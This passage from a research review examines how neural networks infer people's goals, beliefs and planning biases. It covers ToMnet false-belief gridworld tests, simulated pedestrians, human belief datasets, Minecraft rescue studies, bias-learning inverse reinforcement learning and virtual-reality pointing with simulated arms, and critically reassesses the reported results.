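Players who can see the whole grid cannot be wrong about where anything is, so an experiment with them would test only inferences about goals. Beliefs matter when people see part of their surroundings and fill in the rest from memory. Suppose a shop moved the milk yesterday. A customer who walks to the old shelf wants milk and believes it is still there. If she then finds the milk and buys it, the purchase is evidence of her goal but not of her earlier belief.

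Behaviour also reveals less about beliefs than about goals. As long as the customer is right about the milk, a network can predict her route from her goal and the layout of the shop, without considering her beliefs. It needs them only when she is mistaken. Recordings of people contain few such moments, and they are unlabelled.

A simulator removes both difficulties. The programmer can have agents make mistakes as often as training requires, and can read each agent's belief from the program. To learn what real people believe, researchers have to ask them, guess from their behaviour, or control what they find out.

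### A Sally-Anne test in a gridworld

Psychologists use the Sally-Anne test to study children's understanding of false beliefs. A child watches someone leave an object in one place, sees it moved while that person is away, and then has to say where the person thinks it is. Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of this test for ToMnet. Their agents were neural networks with memory that saw only the 5 by 5 block of squares around them. Each agent had to reach a star and then its favourite of four objects. When it stepped on the star, the four objects had a 10% chance of changing places. If this happened out of view, the agent went on acting on the old layout until it saw the new one.

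The experimenters steered agents so that they saw their favourite object and then walked away from it to the star. When the object's old position was within two squares of the star, the agents saw the swap and became far less likely to turn back. When it was farther away, the swap had no effect on their next step. ToMnet, trained on 40 such agents and tested on 40 others, received the entire grid as input, including swaps that the agents missed. It correctly predicted that agents would still turn back if they had missed the swap. Its predictions were less accurate over a wider range of randomly generated grids. The agents' next steps did not depend on changes outside their view, but ToMnet predicted that distant changes would have some influence.

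A ToMnet that had never seen a swap in training gave qualitatively the same results, which is encouraging for transfer. However, the agents were the same kind as in training, and their memory worked the same way. A real customer may forget where the milk was, or hear from a neighbour that the shop has moved it.

These predictions were still about movements. To get explicit beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave each agent an extra output that reported, at every step, how likely each object was to be in each square. They then trained ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' behaviour alone. It learned that agents with a narrow view more often report false beliefs. It easily distinguished blind agents and those with a 3 by 3 view from the others, but hardly separated agents with a 7 by 7 view from those with a 9 by 9 view, because their past behaviour differed little.

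Even here, the label is the agent's report of its belief. The extra output that produced this report used the same memory that guided the agent's movements but did not affect them, so an agent could in principle report one belief and act on another.

Rabinowitz and colleagues expect that this method "will likely not scale in its current form", for two reasons. First, it needs access to other agents' beliefs during training. The simulated agents supplied theirs at every step, but people do so only occasionally, and Rabinowitz and colleagues consider it an empirical question whether such sparse information is enough to train a network. Second, an agent in a grid can be wrong about the locations of only five things, while nobody could list everything a person might be wrong about. People manage by working out a particular belief when they need it, and a network might have to do the same, for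 instance by storing a compressed summary of someone's beliefs that it can query.

### Pedestrians who think a place is closed

Doering and colleagues simplified the problem by fixing the list of possible beliefs in advance. Their simulated pedestrians move around a map with 24 destinations, four for each of six activities such as studying, exercising and getting food. Each pedestrian believes that each destination is either open or closed. All 24 are open, so any belief that one is closed is false.

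In each episode the simulator draws an activity $d$ according to the pedestrian's preferences, and then a destination $v$ among the four places $V(d)$ that serve it. With $b_v=1$ if the pedestrian believes $v$ is open and $b_v=0$ otherwise,

$$P(\text{goal}=v\mid d,b)=\frac{P(v\mid d)\,b_v}{\sum_{u\in V(d)}P(u\mid d)\,b_u}$$

A pedestrian might normally divide her meals among four cafés in the proportions 40, 30, 20 and 10%. If she believes that the first has closed, the proportions for the other three rise to 50, 33 and 17%. If she thinks all four are closed, the simulator draws another activity. She then walks to her destination by one of the shortest routes, with some random variation.

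The network receives ten past trips, five recent trips and the current trip so far. One part of the network, the desire head, estimates preferences from the past trips. A separate belief head estimates beliefs by comparing the past trips with the recent ones. For example, if someone used to visit a café often but has lately stayed away, she may think it is closed. The part that predicts the destination receives only these two estimates and a summary of the current trip, so a user can change the estimated belief by hand and see how the prediction changes. During training, the simulator supplies the correct preferences, beliefs and destinations.

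Doering and colleagues trained the network on 2,040 episodes from 15 pedestrians, with eight patterns of belief about which places were closed, ranging from none to five. With the full path visible, the network correctly identified the destination 55.6% of the time for these pedestrians and 56.9% for new ones. A Bayesian model that was given the rule by which pedestrians move reached 93.1% on the familiar pedestrians. This gap is partly an artefact, because a full path includes the destination and naming the last stop is enough to be right. The network averages over all the steps, which dilutes the last one. With half the path visible, the two were much closer, at 36.3% for the network and 34.8% for the Bayesian model on familiar pedestrians, and 36.1% and 40.4% on new ones.

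The belief head did worse. It classified 76.1% of the places correctly as believed open or believed closed, but the pedestrians believed on average that only 13.5% were closed, so calling every place open would have been right about 86% of the time. Doering and colleagues therefore prefer the F1 score for the places believed closed. F1 combines the share of these places that the network finds with the share of its "closed" verdicts that are correct, and it is high only if both are. It was 33.3% on the episodes used to choose the final network, and somewhat higher in a later check on test episodes. Calling every place open scores zero on this measure, but the opposite strategy of calling every place closed does not:

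| | False beliefs rare | False beliefs common |
|---|---|---|
| Places believed closed | 13.5% | 29.8% |
| Network's F1, familiar pedestrians | 39.0% | 52.4% |
| Network's F1, new pedestrians | 39.6% | 52.1% |
| F1 from calling every place closed | 23.8% | 45.9% |

The right-hand column comes from an additional experiment in which pedestrians held many more false beliefs. Doering and colleagues take the higher F1 there as evidence that the belief head's main problem was a lack of examples. But F1 rises by itself when closed places become more common, and the network's lead over the crude strategy shrank from about 15 points to 6. More examples may help, but these figures don't show that they do.

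Changing the estimated belief by hand also had little effect. In the simulator, a pedestrian who thinks a place is closed never goes there. Yet when the experimenters edited the belief halfway along the path to mark the true destination as closed, the network lowered that destination's probability by only 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. By contrast, replacing the estimated preferences with a hand-made set for another activity raised that activity's probability by about 33 percentage points.

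A version of the network without a belief head predicted destinations about as well as the full one, within one percentage point. Few places were closed, so beliefs seldom determined where a pedestrian went. In tests on people, the destination is often the only thing anyone can check, so a network could score well even if most of the beliefs it inferred were wrong.

### What the new pedestrians had in common with the old

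The new pedestrians differed from the old ones only in their preferences. They chose destinations by the same formula, took near-shortest routes and held the same eight patterns of belief. A further test used two new patterns of belief, and accuracy on full paths stayed at 51.9% for familiar pedestrians and 55.9% for new ones. In the terms used earlier, all of these are held-out agents, and none of them plans differently from the training population.

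The belief head depends especially on the assumption that preferences stay fixed. Simulated pedestrians never change their tastes, so when one stops visiting a café, the cause is either chance or a belief that it has closed. A real person may have given up coffee, changed jobs or found a better café. The network would tend to attribute all of these absences to false beliefs, even though its training labels were accurate. Training on more simulated pedestrians of the same kind would reinforce the error. The remedy is to let preferences drift in the simulator, but beliefs then become harder to infer because a change in preference could also explain the absence.

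Doering and colleagues say it is an open question whether their approach is valid for real movement data. They assume that people act on a desire and a set of beliefs from a known list, pursue one goal per trip, keep the same beliefs throughout the trip and walk efficiently. If people took strongly irrational routes, their paths would no longer indicate their goals. Doering and colleagues propose moving to richer simulators first and then to real recordings with substitute labels. Desires are easier to label because past destinations reveal something about them. Signs of belief, such as a detour that begins only after an announcement, are noisy for any one person but might be usable across many people.

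### Asking people, or watching their eyes

One way to get belief labels from people is to have them say what they are thinking. In *BOSS*, Duan, Yu and colleagues (2022) had ten pairs of participants cooperate across two tables without talking to each other. One participant received a task, such as circling words on a magazine cover, and had to show by gestures which object the partner should pick up, in this case a marker. Each participant said aloud what object they had in mind every time it changed, and both wore headphones playing white noise so they couldn't hear each other. Annotators used the sound recordings to label each frame of video.

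Unlike in most data sets, the participants supply these labels themselves. But someone who says "marker" may believe the partner wants the marker, may be planning to ask for it, or may only have noticed it. The labels also lag behind the thoughts, because speaking takes time.

The best network Duan and colleagues tried picked the right one of 27 objects 24.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% for guessing. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) reached 72.9% in *Explicit Modelling of Theory of Mind for Belief Prediction*, after correcting the recorded positions of the objects. Their network has one part for each of the two people and combines what the parts have stored. They trained and tested it entirely on recordings of people.

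Much of this accuracy may not come from reading non-verbal behaviour. When Bortoletto and colleagues removed the data on gaze and posture, accuracy rose slightly, to 73.6%. When they kept gaze and posture but removed the positions of the objects, it fell to 47.8%. The video still showed the participants' gestures, and the gaze data had faults that Bortoletto and colleagues could not correct because the published videos hide people's faces. Even so, the network seems to have relied heavily on which objects were on the table. Duan and colleagues had also divided their videos into training and test sets at random instead of by pair, so the test measured accuracy on people the network had seen in training more than on strangers.

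Bortoletto and colleagues also used recordings of 12 people in everyday situations from *Learning Triadic Belief Dynamics in Nonverbal Communication from Videos* (Fan, Qiu and colleagues, 2021). The labels describe changes in a person's belief about an object: the person becomes aware of it, learns something new about it, loses track of it, or does none of these. Fan and colleagues used eye trackers to help with the labelling, but these record where people looked, and someone still has to infer what they concluded. The network had an average F1 of 0.488, compared with 0.375 for Fan and colleagues' hand-designed model and about 0.10 for chance.

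The data set also marks which beliefs are false. The best versions were 78% accurate on false beliefs about objects, the kind used in the Sally-Anne test, but this result cannot show that they recognised a false belief. Of the 103 false beliefs about objects in the test set, 100 have the label "no change", because people with false beliefs have usually missed something. A program that always answered "no change" would score 97%. The networks' training data did not favour that answer, since "new information" was the most common label there for people's own beliefs.

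### Players in simulated search and rescue

In the remaining studies, players searched a damaged office building for injured victims in the video game Minecraft. One of these, *Predicting Human Strategies in Simulated Search and Rescue Task* (Jain, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), trained networks on simulated agents and tested them on people. The networks were general sequence models without ToMnet's design. They predicted strategies and movements, and were not scored on beliefs. This study is close to an experiment that nobody appears to have run, which is to train ToMnet on simulated agents and test it on people.

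Jain and colleagues watched a few people play and built some of their habits into the simulated rescuers, which sometimes chose a second-best target, planned in terms of rooms instead of single steps, and mixed greedy exploration with longer-term plans. The researchers tested the networks on 18 recordings of human players. The networks had to predict whether a player was saving the critically injured first or treating victims in the order the player found them, and which of 26 areas the player would enter next.

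| Predictor | Rescue strategy | Next area |
|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| Networks trained on simulated rescuers | 70.7% | 67.0% |
| Hand-written rules | 98.8% | 68.5% |

The human observers judged only a sample of moments, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the others. The hand-written rules are a more informative comparison because they identified the strategy almost perfectly from a few events, such as a player walking past a lightly injured victim. This shows that the recordings contained the evidence and that the network missed much of it. The rules were hardly better than the network at predicting the next area, perhaps because players' choices of room are hard for anyone to predict. Jain and colleagues published no score on held-out simulated rescuers and trained no comparison network on people, so we can't calculate how much the network's performance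 dropped between simulated rescuers and people, or how far it fell short of a network trained on people.

Simulated data can also supplement human data. Zhao (2022) found in *Coordinating Heterogeneous Teams for Urban Search and Rescue* that adding a synthetic data set could halve the error of such predictors.

Guo, Jena and colleagues, in *Transfer Learning for Human Navigation and Triage Strategies Prediction*, had more recordings of people but used them for only one of their two networks. They trained the movement network on up to 146 recordings from two buildings and tested it on 33 more from the larger building. They reported its average error on a numerical encoding of recently visited rooms, which can't be converted into a percentage of correct predictions. They trained the rescue-strategy network on rule-based simulated rescuers and tested it on others of the same kind, so its results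 are not evidence of how well it predicts people, despite the paper's title. Neither network had belief labels, although Guo and colleagues open by stressing that an assistant must understand what rescuers believe.

In *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021) did model beliefs, using 75 recordings of human players and holding out a fifth for testing. A hand-written rule turned what each player had seen into a map of what the player supposedly believed, and a neural network used the map to predict which room or victim the player would go to next. The basic network was right 73.0% of the time. Accuracy rose to 84.1% when they also trained it to represent ten concepts people can interpret, such as having a critical victim in view.

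These percentages measure goInference about goals only, and nobody compared the map with what players really believed. The rule adds everything a player sees to the map with certainty, then lets that certainty fade a little at each step of about half a second. With ten types of block, for example, the remembered difference between a known square and an unknown one halves in less than four seconds. People surely remember the location of a staircase for longer than that. The network could still predict well, since it learned from human recordings and could adapt to a distorted map, but an assistant that used the map to decide what to remind a player of would interrupt constantly.

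The same recordings contain a better label because the experimenters controlled what they told each player. A device in the game beeped once near a room with an ordinary victim and twice near one with a critical victim. Only some players knew what the beeps meant, and some also did not know that critical victims were worth more points and took longer to treat. Oguntola and colleagues used these differences as three of their ten concepts. Without those three, the best accuracy fell from 84.1% to 77.9%, which suggests that players' knowledge affected where they went.

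This would allow a direct test of transfer for beliefs. Researchers could simulate rescuers who understand the beeps and rescuers who do not, train a network to tell them apart, and then test whether it can identify which human players had received the explanation. Jain and colleagues already asked human observers about rescuers' knowledge, and those answers could serve as a comparison. Whether a player received the explanation is an imperfect label for what they believe, because a player can forget an instruction or work out the meaning of the beeps alone. The test would also cover only the few beliefs that an experimenter can give people, which excludes the customer's belief about the milk.

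## Simulated demonstrators with human-like biases

Most of the simulated agents described so far plan well and go wrong only by chance or because they missed something. People also make the same kinds of mistake repeatedly. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and finishes too late. A program that models only random mistakes can't determine whether she wanted to finish earlier or later than she did. One that assumes she overvalues immediate rewards may infer that she enjoys writing through the night.

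A programmer could write this bias into a model, but nobody has a complete list of human biases. Shah and colleagues therefore asked whether a neural network could simultaneously learn how someone plans and what they want. Unlike ToMnet, their network must infer a reward for every square of a grid.

### Why more observation does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's result is an obstacle to this idea. They show that any behaviour fits any reward under some planner, and that preferring simple explanations does not resolve the ambiguity. The first claim is true because a planner that returns the person's policy $\pi$ whatever reward it receives is compatible with every reward.

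The second half compares how much code each explanation needs. Given $\pi$, a few extra lines are enough to pair that planner with a reward of zero everywhere. A few lines are also enough to give every action the person takes a reward of 1 and every other action 0, and to add a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. A realistic pair of planner and reward needs more code because it has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate, and how much for wine. Reversing that pair, so that the planner minimises the opposite reward, adds hardly any code.

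Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity persists no matter how many environments the observer sees, so the observer needs what they call "normative assumptions" about rewards or planners. Other ambiguities in inferring rewards are milder. Doubling all of a person's rewards doesn't change their preferences, and watching a perfect planner in enough different environments resolves some of the remaining ambiguity.

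Shah and colleagues tried two such assumptions. The first is that the observer is given the demonstrator's rewards in some tasks. It can then reject planners that minimise reward or return the same behaviour for every reward, because they predict the wrong actions in those tasks. The second is that the demonstrator is close to optimal, which rules out a planner that minimises reward. Both also require the demonstrator to plan in the same way across similar tasks, so that a planner learned in one grid applies to the next.

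### The demonstrators and the two methods

Each grid had 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a positive or negative reward. The demonstrator could stay put or move in four directions, and a move sometimes sent it sideways instead. Shah and colleagues wrote six demonstrators:

- an optimal planner;
- a naive discounter, which stops at a small reward on the way to a large one, like the diner at the donut store;
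- a sophisticated discounter, which foresees the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous route around it;
- a myopic planner, which looks only a few steps ahead and may never consider a large reward far away;
- an overconfident planner, which underestimates the risk of slipping and walks right beside penalty squares;
- an underconfident planner, which makes wide detours around them.

Six of the twelve simulated demonstrators were noisy versions of the other six. The noisy versions were more likely to choose better actions but did not always do so. The network received 8,000 demonstrations from one demonstrator at a time. Each demonstration was a complete policy for one grid, covering even the squares the demonstrator would never reach.

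The network itself, a value iteration network, imitates a standard planning calculation in which the value of each square depends on the values of its neighbours. It takes a map $w_i$ and a reward $r_i$ and outputs a policy, which training compares with the demonstrator's policy $\pi_i$:

$$\min_{\theta,\,r}\ \sum_i \mathcal L\big(f_\theta(w_i,r_i),\,\pi_i\big)$$

Training can adjust the planner's weights $\theta$, the rewards, or both. In the known-rewards method, 7,000 of the grids come with their true rewards. Training first fits the planner to these grids, then keeps it fixed and adjusts the rewards to best explain the demonstrator's behaviour in the other 1,000.

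The near-optimality method works without the true rewards for any of the 8,000 grids. It first trains the planner network to imitate 7,000 simulated policies of an optimal agent. It then estimates the demonstrator's rewards, and finally adjusts the planner and the reward estimates together. Only the initial training on the optimal agent keeps the learned planner close to optimal.

For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network only on simulated optimal agents, or only on simulated noisily rational ones, then used it to infer rewards without adapting its planner to the demonstrator. These comparison networks resemble a theory-of-mind network that is trained in simulation and then applied to someone who plans differently from the simulated agents.

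### What learning the planner gained

Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring how much of the true reward the plan collected, as a percentage of the maximum. The first row of the table gives their averages. The other two rows are averages of their scores for the demonstrators with and without noise.

| Demonstrators | Assumed optimal | Assumed noisily rational | Learned, known rewards | Learned, near-optimality | Exact planning calculation |
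|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Six without noise | 86.6 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 95.8 |
| Six with noise | 47.4 | 84.8 | 92.5 | 85.8 | 48.1 |

On average, networks that learned the demonstrator's planner did better than networks that assumed one. But without noise, the network that assumed an optimal demonstrator did as well as those that learned, although five of the six demonstrators were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator usually still reaches the best square, so an observer that assumes optimality can identify the square and plan its own route there. The biases in these grids affected the route more than the destination, unlike a bias that determines where a person ends up.

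Noise lowered the scores far more. The worst result, 7.0%, came from treating the noisy overconfident demonstrator as optimal. Overconfidence explains little of this, since treating the noisy demonstrator with no other bias as optimal gave only 8.5%. The network that assumed noisy rationality reached 84.1% on the noisy overconfident demonstrator, compared with 79.2% for the known-rewards method.

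Learning a systematic bias helped most clearly with the noisy discounters. Assuming noisy rationality gave 77.3% for the naive discounter and 74.5% for the sophisticated one, while the known-rewards method gave 98.5% and 98.8%. The near-optimality method gave only 75.8% and 77.0%, so the network needed examples with known rewards to correct for these demonstrators' bias.

Learning the planner also reduced the reward recovered, because a neural network only approximates planning. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the known-rewards method and 88.5% for the near-optimality method. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their figures support this for demonstrators without noise, where the exact calculation recovered about nine points more despite ignoring the biases.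 With noisy demonstrators, it did about as badly as the network that assumed optimality. People's behavior is noisy, so the case against learning biases is weaker than the conclusion suggests.

The most important result for simulated training is that the near-optimality method's score fell from 86.4% to 2.6% when it did not start with simulated optimal agents. Yet the network trained without them predicted actions better than any other for all twelve demonstrators. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls but kept the rewards, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started with simulated agents. Its planner and rewards only had to fit each other, so they could predict behaviour well without matching what the demonstrator wanted. An experimenter who scored only the predicted actions would have chosen the network with nearly worthless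 rewards.

### The assumption that a simulated population supplies

The simulated optimal agents therefore made up for a shortage of data and also gave the network a starting assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. Any observer trained on simulated agents with goal labels gets such an assumption from the planner the programmer wrote. This amounts to the known-rewards method with the simulator in place of the person. Recordings of people can replace the assumption only if someone also knows what those people wanted.

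If people plan differently from the simulated agents, the observer will misread their goals. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured this error in small simulated decision problems, some with only ten states and two possible actions. They gave each simulated person one of eight departures from perfect planning, such as excessive optimism or short-sightedness, and used exact Bayesian inference to avoid approximation error. Treating a systematically biased agent as noisily rational could be worse than keeping the initial guess. But an observer that assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A simulator may therefore be useful even if it gets human biases only roughly right.

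Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make behaviour more informative if the observer models it correctly. In one of their examples, a far-sighted driver merges in the same way whether or not she cares about speed, so her driving does not reveal her preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she cares about speed and stays in lane if she does not. In the random decision problems, seven of the eight departures from perfect planning let the observer learn more, at some strength, than perfect planning did.

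Some wrong assumptions leave no trace in behaviour. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who repeatedly chooses among options that either succeed or fail. She perceives a success correctly with probability *u* and mistakes a failure for a success with probability *v*. An option that really succeeds with probability $\mu$ then seems to her to succeed with probability

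$$\nu=u\mu+v(1-\mu)$$

If a user recognises every success but mistakes half of her failures for successes, an option that works 40% of the time seems to her to work 70% of the time. She then makes each choice with the same probability as an unbiased user whose option really works 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can only guess which of the two users made them.

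They also prove that intervention can expose confirmation bias, in which the distortion depends on what the user already believes. The observer makes a favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a strongly biased one explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. It is still an open question whether watching alone could reveal this bias. These results come from theory and simulation. Outside an experiment, making a product fail on purpose would seldom be acceptable.

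Other recent work weakens the assumptions instead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) works out which rewards are possible if each demonstrator is only assumed to be within a given distance of optimal, though someone still has to specify that distance. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning how people fall short of optimal assume that each person's policy stays fixed. A person still learning a task violates that assumption, and so would one who planned differently in two similar grids.

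### How far the simulated biases stand in for people

Shah and colleagues tested no people, which they name as a core limitation. Chan and colleagues explain that such studies rely on simulation because experimenters cannot choose which biases a participant has, and cannot find out the participant's reward without relying on assumptions about human error that the study was supposed to test.

The scores therefore measure how well a network recovers the goals of agents with programmed biases. Each demonstrator had one bias, with or without noise, and applied it the same way in every grid, whereas a person may be overconfident about a familiar route, cautious on a new one and distracted on both.

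The amount of data is also unrealistic. At least half of the 196 squares in each grid were open, so 8,000 complete policies contain at least 784,000 decisions by a single planner. A person making one decision per second for eight hours a day would need more than five working weeks to produce them. Pooling many people's decisions would supply enough data, but the method assumes that all the data come from the same planner. For future work, Shah and colleagues propose meta-learning a prior over planners, which would let a network adapt to a new demonstrator from less data, and mention ToMnet as a way to add beliefs.

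Estimating a bias takes less data if its form is fixed in advance. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) assumed that drivers plan well but consider only some of the objects around them. They used three numbers to describe which vehicles a driver tended to notice. For each of 215 simulated drivers, about 12 minutes of driving in scenes from real traffic recordings was enough to estimate these numbers. The method was also given the drivers' reward. Banerjee and colleagues describe validation on human behaviour as an important next step.

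A smaller experiment in the same work used a simulated driver that tended to overlook ice. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a standard model that assumes full attention, so its structure didn't match the driver's. They allowed the model to add a reward for driving on ice, random errors and a different discount rate. The fitted driver still moved more erratically than the original and mostly visited only one of the two ice patches that the original crossed about equally often.

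### Tests on human data

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) had already applied the known-rewards idea to people. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing site. The method assumed that players act sensibly on a mistaken belief about how the controls work, and inferred this belief from tasks with known goals. The inferred belief explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. An assistant then used it to infer which movement a player intended and carried it out.

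Reddy and colleagues needed several tasks for this, because if a player has only one goal, a model in which every action leads straight to that goal explains everything she does. They also report that learning usually became too difficult when the rewards were unknown, so the study does not show that a network can learn people's biases and goals together from scratch.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, avoided naming any bias. They started from the observation that people are consistent. If a commuter takes a longer route to work four days in a row, a model of noisy rationality with a known reward still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because it treats each choice as a fresh random error. Laidlaw and Dragan instead built a population of complete policies, in which a policy $\pi$ with expected reward $J(\pi)$ has probability

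$$p(\pi)\propto\exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big)$$

In the simulated population, good policies are more common than bad ones, but each imperfect policy repeats its own mistakes. After a commuter has taken the longer route for four days, the model therefore predicts the longer route again. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, a model built this way without human recordings predicted real players far better than noisy rationality did, and about as well as a model trained to imitate people. This is good evidence that a simulated population can help predict people whose biases nobody has listed. However, the model was given the game's reward and built on the assumption that players were close to optimal. Laidlaw and Dragan hope the method will also improve inferences about unknown rewards, but they did not test this on the players.

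Physical tasks raise the same problem of separating causes. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, trained a network on simulated actors with many combinations of beliefs, preferences and errors, then used it to analyse people throwing bean bags, sliding virtual pucks and producing a requested force. Someone who throws short may expect targets to be near or particularly dislike overshooting. In simulations, Straub and colleagues could tell these explanations apart by varying how clearly the actor saw the target. In the human force data, different assumptions about one participant's preferences led to very different estimates of their expectations. The model could describe the behaviour, but the data contained no independent record of the participant's beliefs or preferences.

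The most recent test on people concerns how far ahead they plan. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their model learns both a reward and a planning depth that varies with the situation. They trained it on human data from the start and tested it on new episodes by the same participants. The table gives the percentage of actions that each method predicted correctly.

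| Method | Crossing the road | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning with unlimited foresight | 54.9 | 62.9 |
| Reward learning with one planning depth | 61.0 | 65.4 |
| Reward learning with depth that varies | 64.7 | 71.8 |
| Imitation without rewards | 68.9 | 79.4 |
| Rule based on time to collision | 48.5 | 79.4 |

Allowing for limited foresight improved the predictions, but plain imitation was still better, and on the highway a simple rule matched it. None of these scores measures whether the inferred rewards were right. The models with unlimited and varying foresight learned similar rewards, with average correlations of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for the highway. This suggests that the choice of model had little effect on the rewards, but both sets of rewards could still differ from what participants wanted.

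Kim and colleagues looked for evidence outside the recorded behaviour by comparing the inferred planning depth with questionnaire scores. Among the people crossing the road, those with higher anxiety scores tended to have planning depth that varied less (a correlation of −0.295, p = .033). The correlation weakened to −0.225 and was no longer significant (p = .108) once the researchers controlled for participants' game scores.

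## Virtual-reality pointing: a network trained only on simulated bodies infers people's targets

In the road-crossing and highway studies, nobody could check the inferred rewards against what the participants really wanted. In virtual-reality pointing, the experimenter can tell each participant which object to select, so the inferred target can be checked. Moon and colleagues used such a task to compare two networks of the same design, one trained on simulated movements and the other on human movements. Most studies lack this comparison. When both were tested on people, the network trained on simulated movements did almost as well as the one trained on human movements.

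Participants wore a headset and held a controller that projected a ray, like a laser pointer, towards a grid of spheres five metres away. When the ray passed through a starting object, one sphere turned blue, and the participant had to aim at it and click as quickly and accurately as possible. The dense grid had 7 by 7 spheres, 1.44 degrees apart as seen by the participant, and the wide grid had 9 by 7 spheres, 6 degrees apart. The network received the movement of the ray and the position and size of every sphere, and had to infer the target before the participant clicked. Unlike ToMnet, it received no earlier episodes, so it inferred a goal without first learning about the individual.

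### A simulated arm that learns to point

The simulated users had a standard biomechanical model of the human arm, with three kinds of rotation at the shoulder, one at the elbow and three at the wrist. Models of this type have also predicted how people type on virtual keyboards and track moving targets, according to *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025). Every 50 milliseconds, a neural network received the view from a simulated eye and the state of the joints. It then chose a force for each rotation and whether to click. It learned to do this by reinforcement learning, with the reward

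$$r_t=-0.0025\,\lVert j_t\rVert^2+\begin{cases}10 & \text{after a correct click}\\ -w_{\text{fail}} & \text{after a wrong click}\\ -0.05 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $j_t$ is the jerk of the pointer (how abruptly its acceleration changes), used as a measure of effort. There are twenty steps in a second, so each second of delay loses the simulated user one point. The penalty for a wrong click, $w_{\text{fail}}$, ranged from 0.1 to 1, equivalent to a tenth of a second's delay for the least cautious simulated users and a full second's delay for the most cautious.

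The arm did not carry out its commands exactly. If the network chose the command $a^*$, the joint received

$$a=a^*(1+\epsilon_{\text{sig}})+\epsilon_{\text{con}}$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1. The first error term grows with the strength of the command, as it does in human muscles, so fast movements are less precise. The second is the same for strong and weak commands.

Simulated users differed in limb size (85 to 110% of the standard model), in the amount of noise at the shoulder, elbow and wrist (25 to 125% each), and in $w_{\text{fail}}$. Eye position and torso tilt also varied slightly from trial to trial. The control network received each user's settings as inputs, so it could learn to point differently for a user with an unsteady wrist than for one with a steady wrist.

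The training data included no recordings of people pointing at these grids. But the simulator did contain a good deal of human data, because its joint limits and typical error size came from earlier measurements of people. Moon and colleagues also acknowledge that such simulators still need manual tuning for each application, including the reward weights.

### Turning a movement into probabilities

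Training the simulated users took about 40 hours on one computer. They then produced about 65,000 trials in two hours, each labelled with its target. A second network learned from these trials to convert the observed part of a movement, $y_t$, into a probability density over target positions. It used a normalising flow, which reshapes a bell curve through learned, reversible steps. The resulting density can have several peaks, for example one at each of two neighbouring spheres when both are still plausible targets.

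The system evaluates this density at the position $\theta_i$ of each sphere and picks the sphere $i^*$ with the highest value. Its confidence is that sphere's share of the total:

$$C_t=\frac{p(\theta_{i^*}\mid y_t)}{\sum_i p(\theta_i\mid y_t)}$$

During one participant's movement, confidence was 7% after a quarter of a second, 21% after half a second, 94% after three quarters and almost 100% after one second. Each inference took 5 to 10 milliseconds, fast enough to run while someone is pointing.

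### How closely the simulated users resembled people

Moon and colleagues recorded 20 people, who completed 1,020 trials each. The table compares their averages with those of the simulated users.

| Grid and targets | Time, people | Time, simulated | Wrong clicks, people | Wrong clicks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, large | 1.17 s | 1.36 s | 14.0% | 15.8% |
| Dense, small | 1.63 s | 1.75 s | 23.8% | 26.2% |
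| Wide, large | 1.41 s | 1.55 s | 20.3% | 17.4% |
| Wide, small | 1.93 s | 2.10 s | 30.7% | 40.3% |

The simulated users had difficulty in the same conditions as real users. Their times also followed Fitts' law, an established rule that pointing takes longer when targets are smaller or farther away. Moon and colleagues call the match faithful because every simulated average lies within one standard deviation of the human one. This test is lenient because the standard deviation measures how much individuals differ, and an average over 20 people varies much less than individuals do. The simulated users were slower than real users in all four conditions, and in the dense grid with large targets the difference was about four times the standard error of the human average.

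There is no accepted standard for deciding whether a match like this is good enough. *Mind & Motion* (2025) says that agreement on how to evaluate simulated users is an important step that is still missing, and that one benchmark probably couldn't suit every use. For an observer, the more relevant test is whether a network trained on the simulated movements can interpret real ones.

### The shortfall against human training

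After the first 80% of a movement, the simulation-trained network identified the target correctly in 88% of the human trials. Random guessing among the 25 or 26 possible targets would be right about 4% of the time.

The human-trained network was trained on 16 of the 20 participants and tested on the other four, with the groups rotated so that everyone was tested. It was slightly more accurate than the simulation-trained network throughout the movement, though its lead became marginal towards the end. The main paper reports no accuracy on held-out simulated users, so the drop in accuracy from simulated users to real people is unknown.

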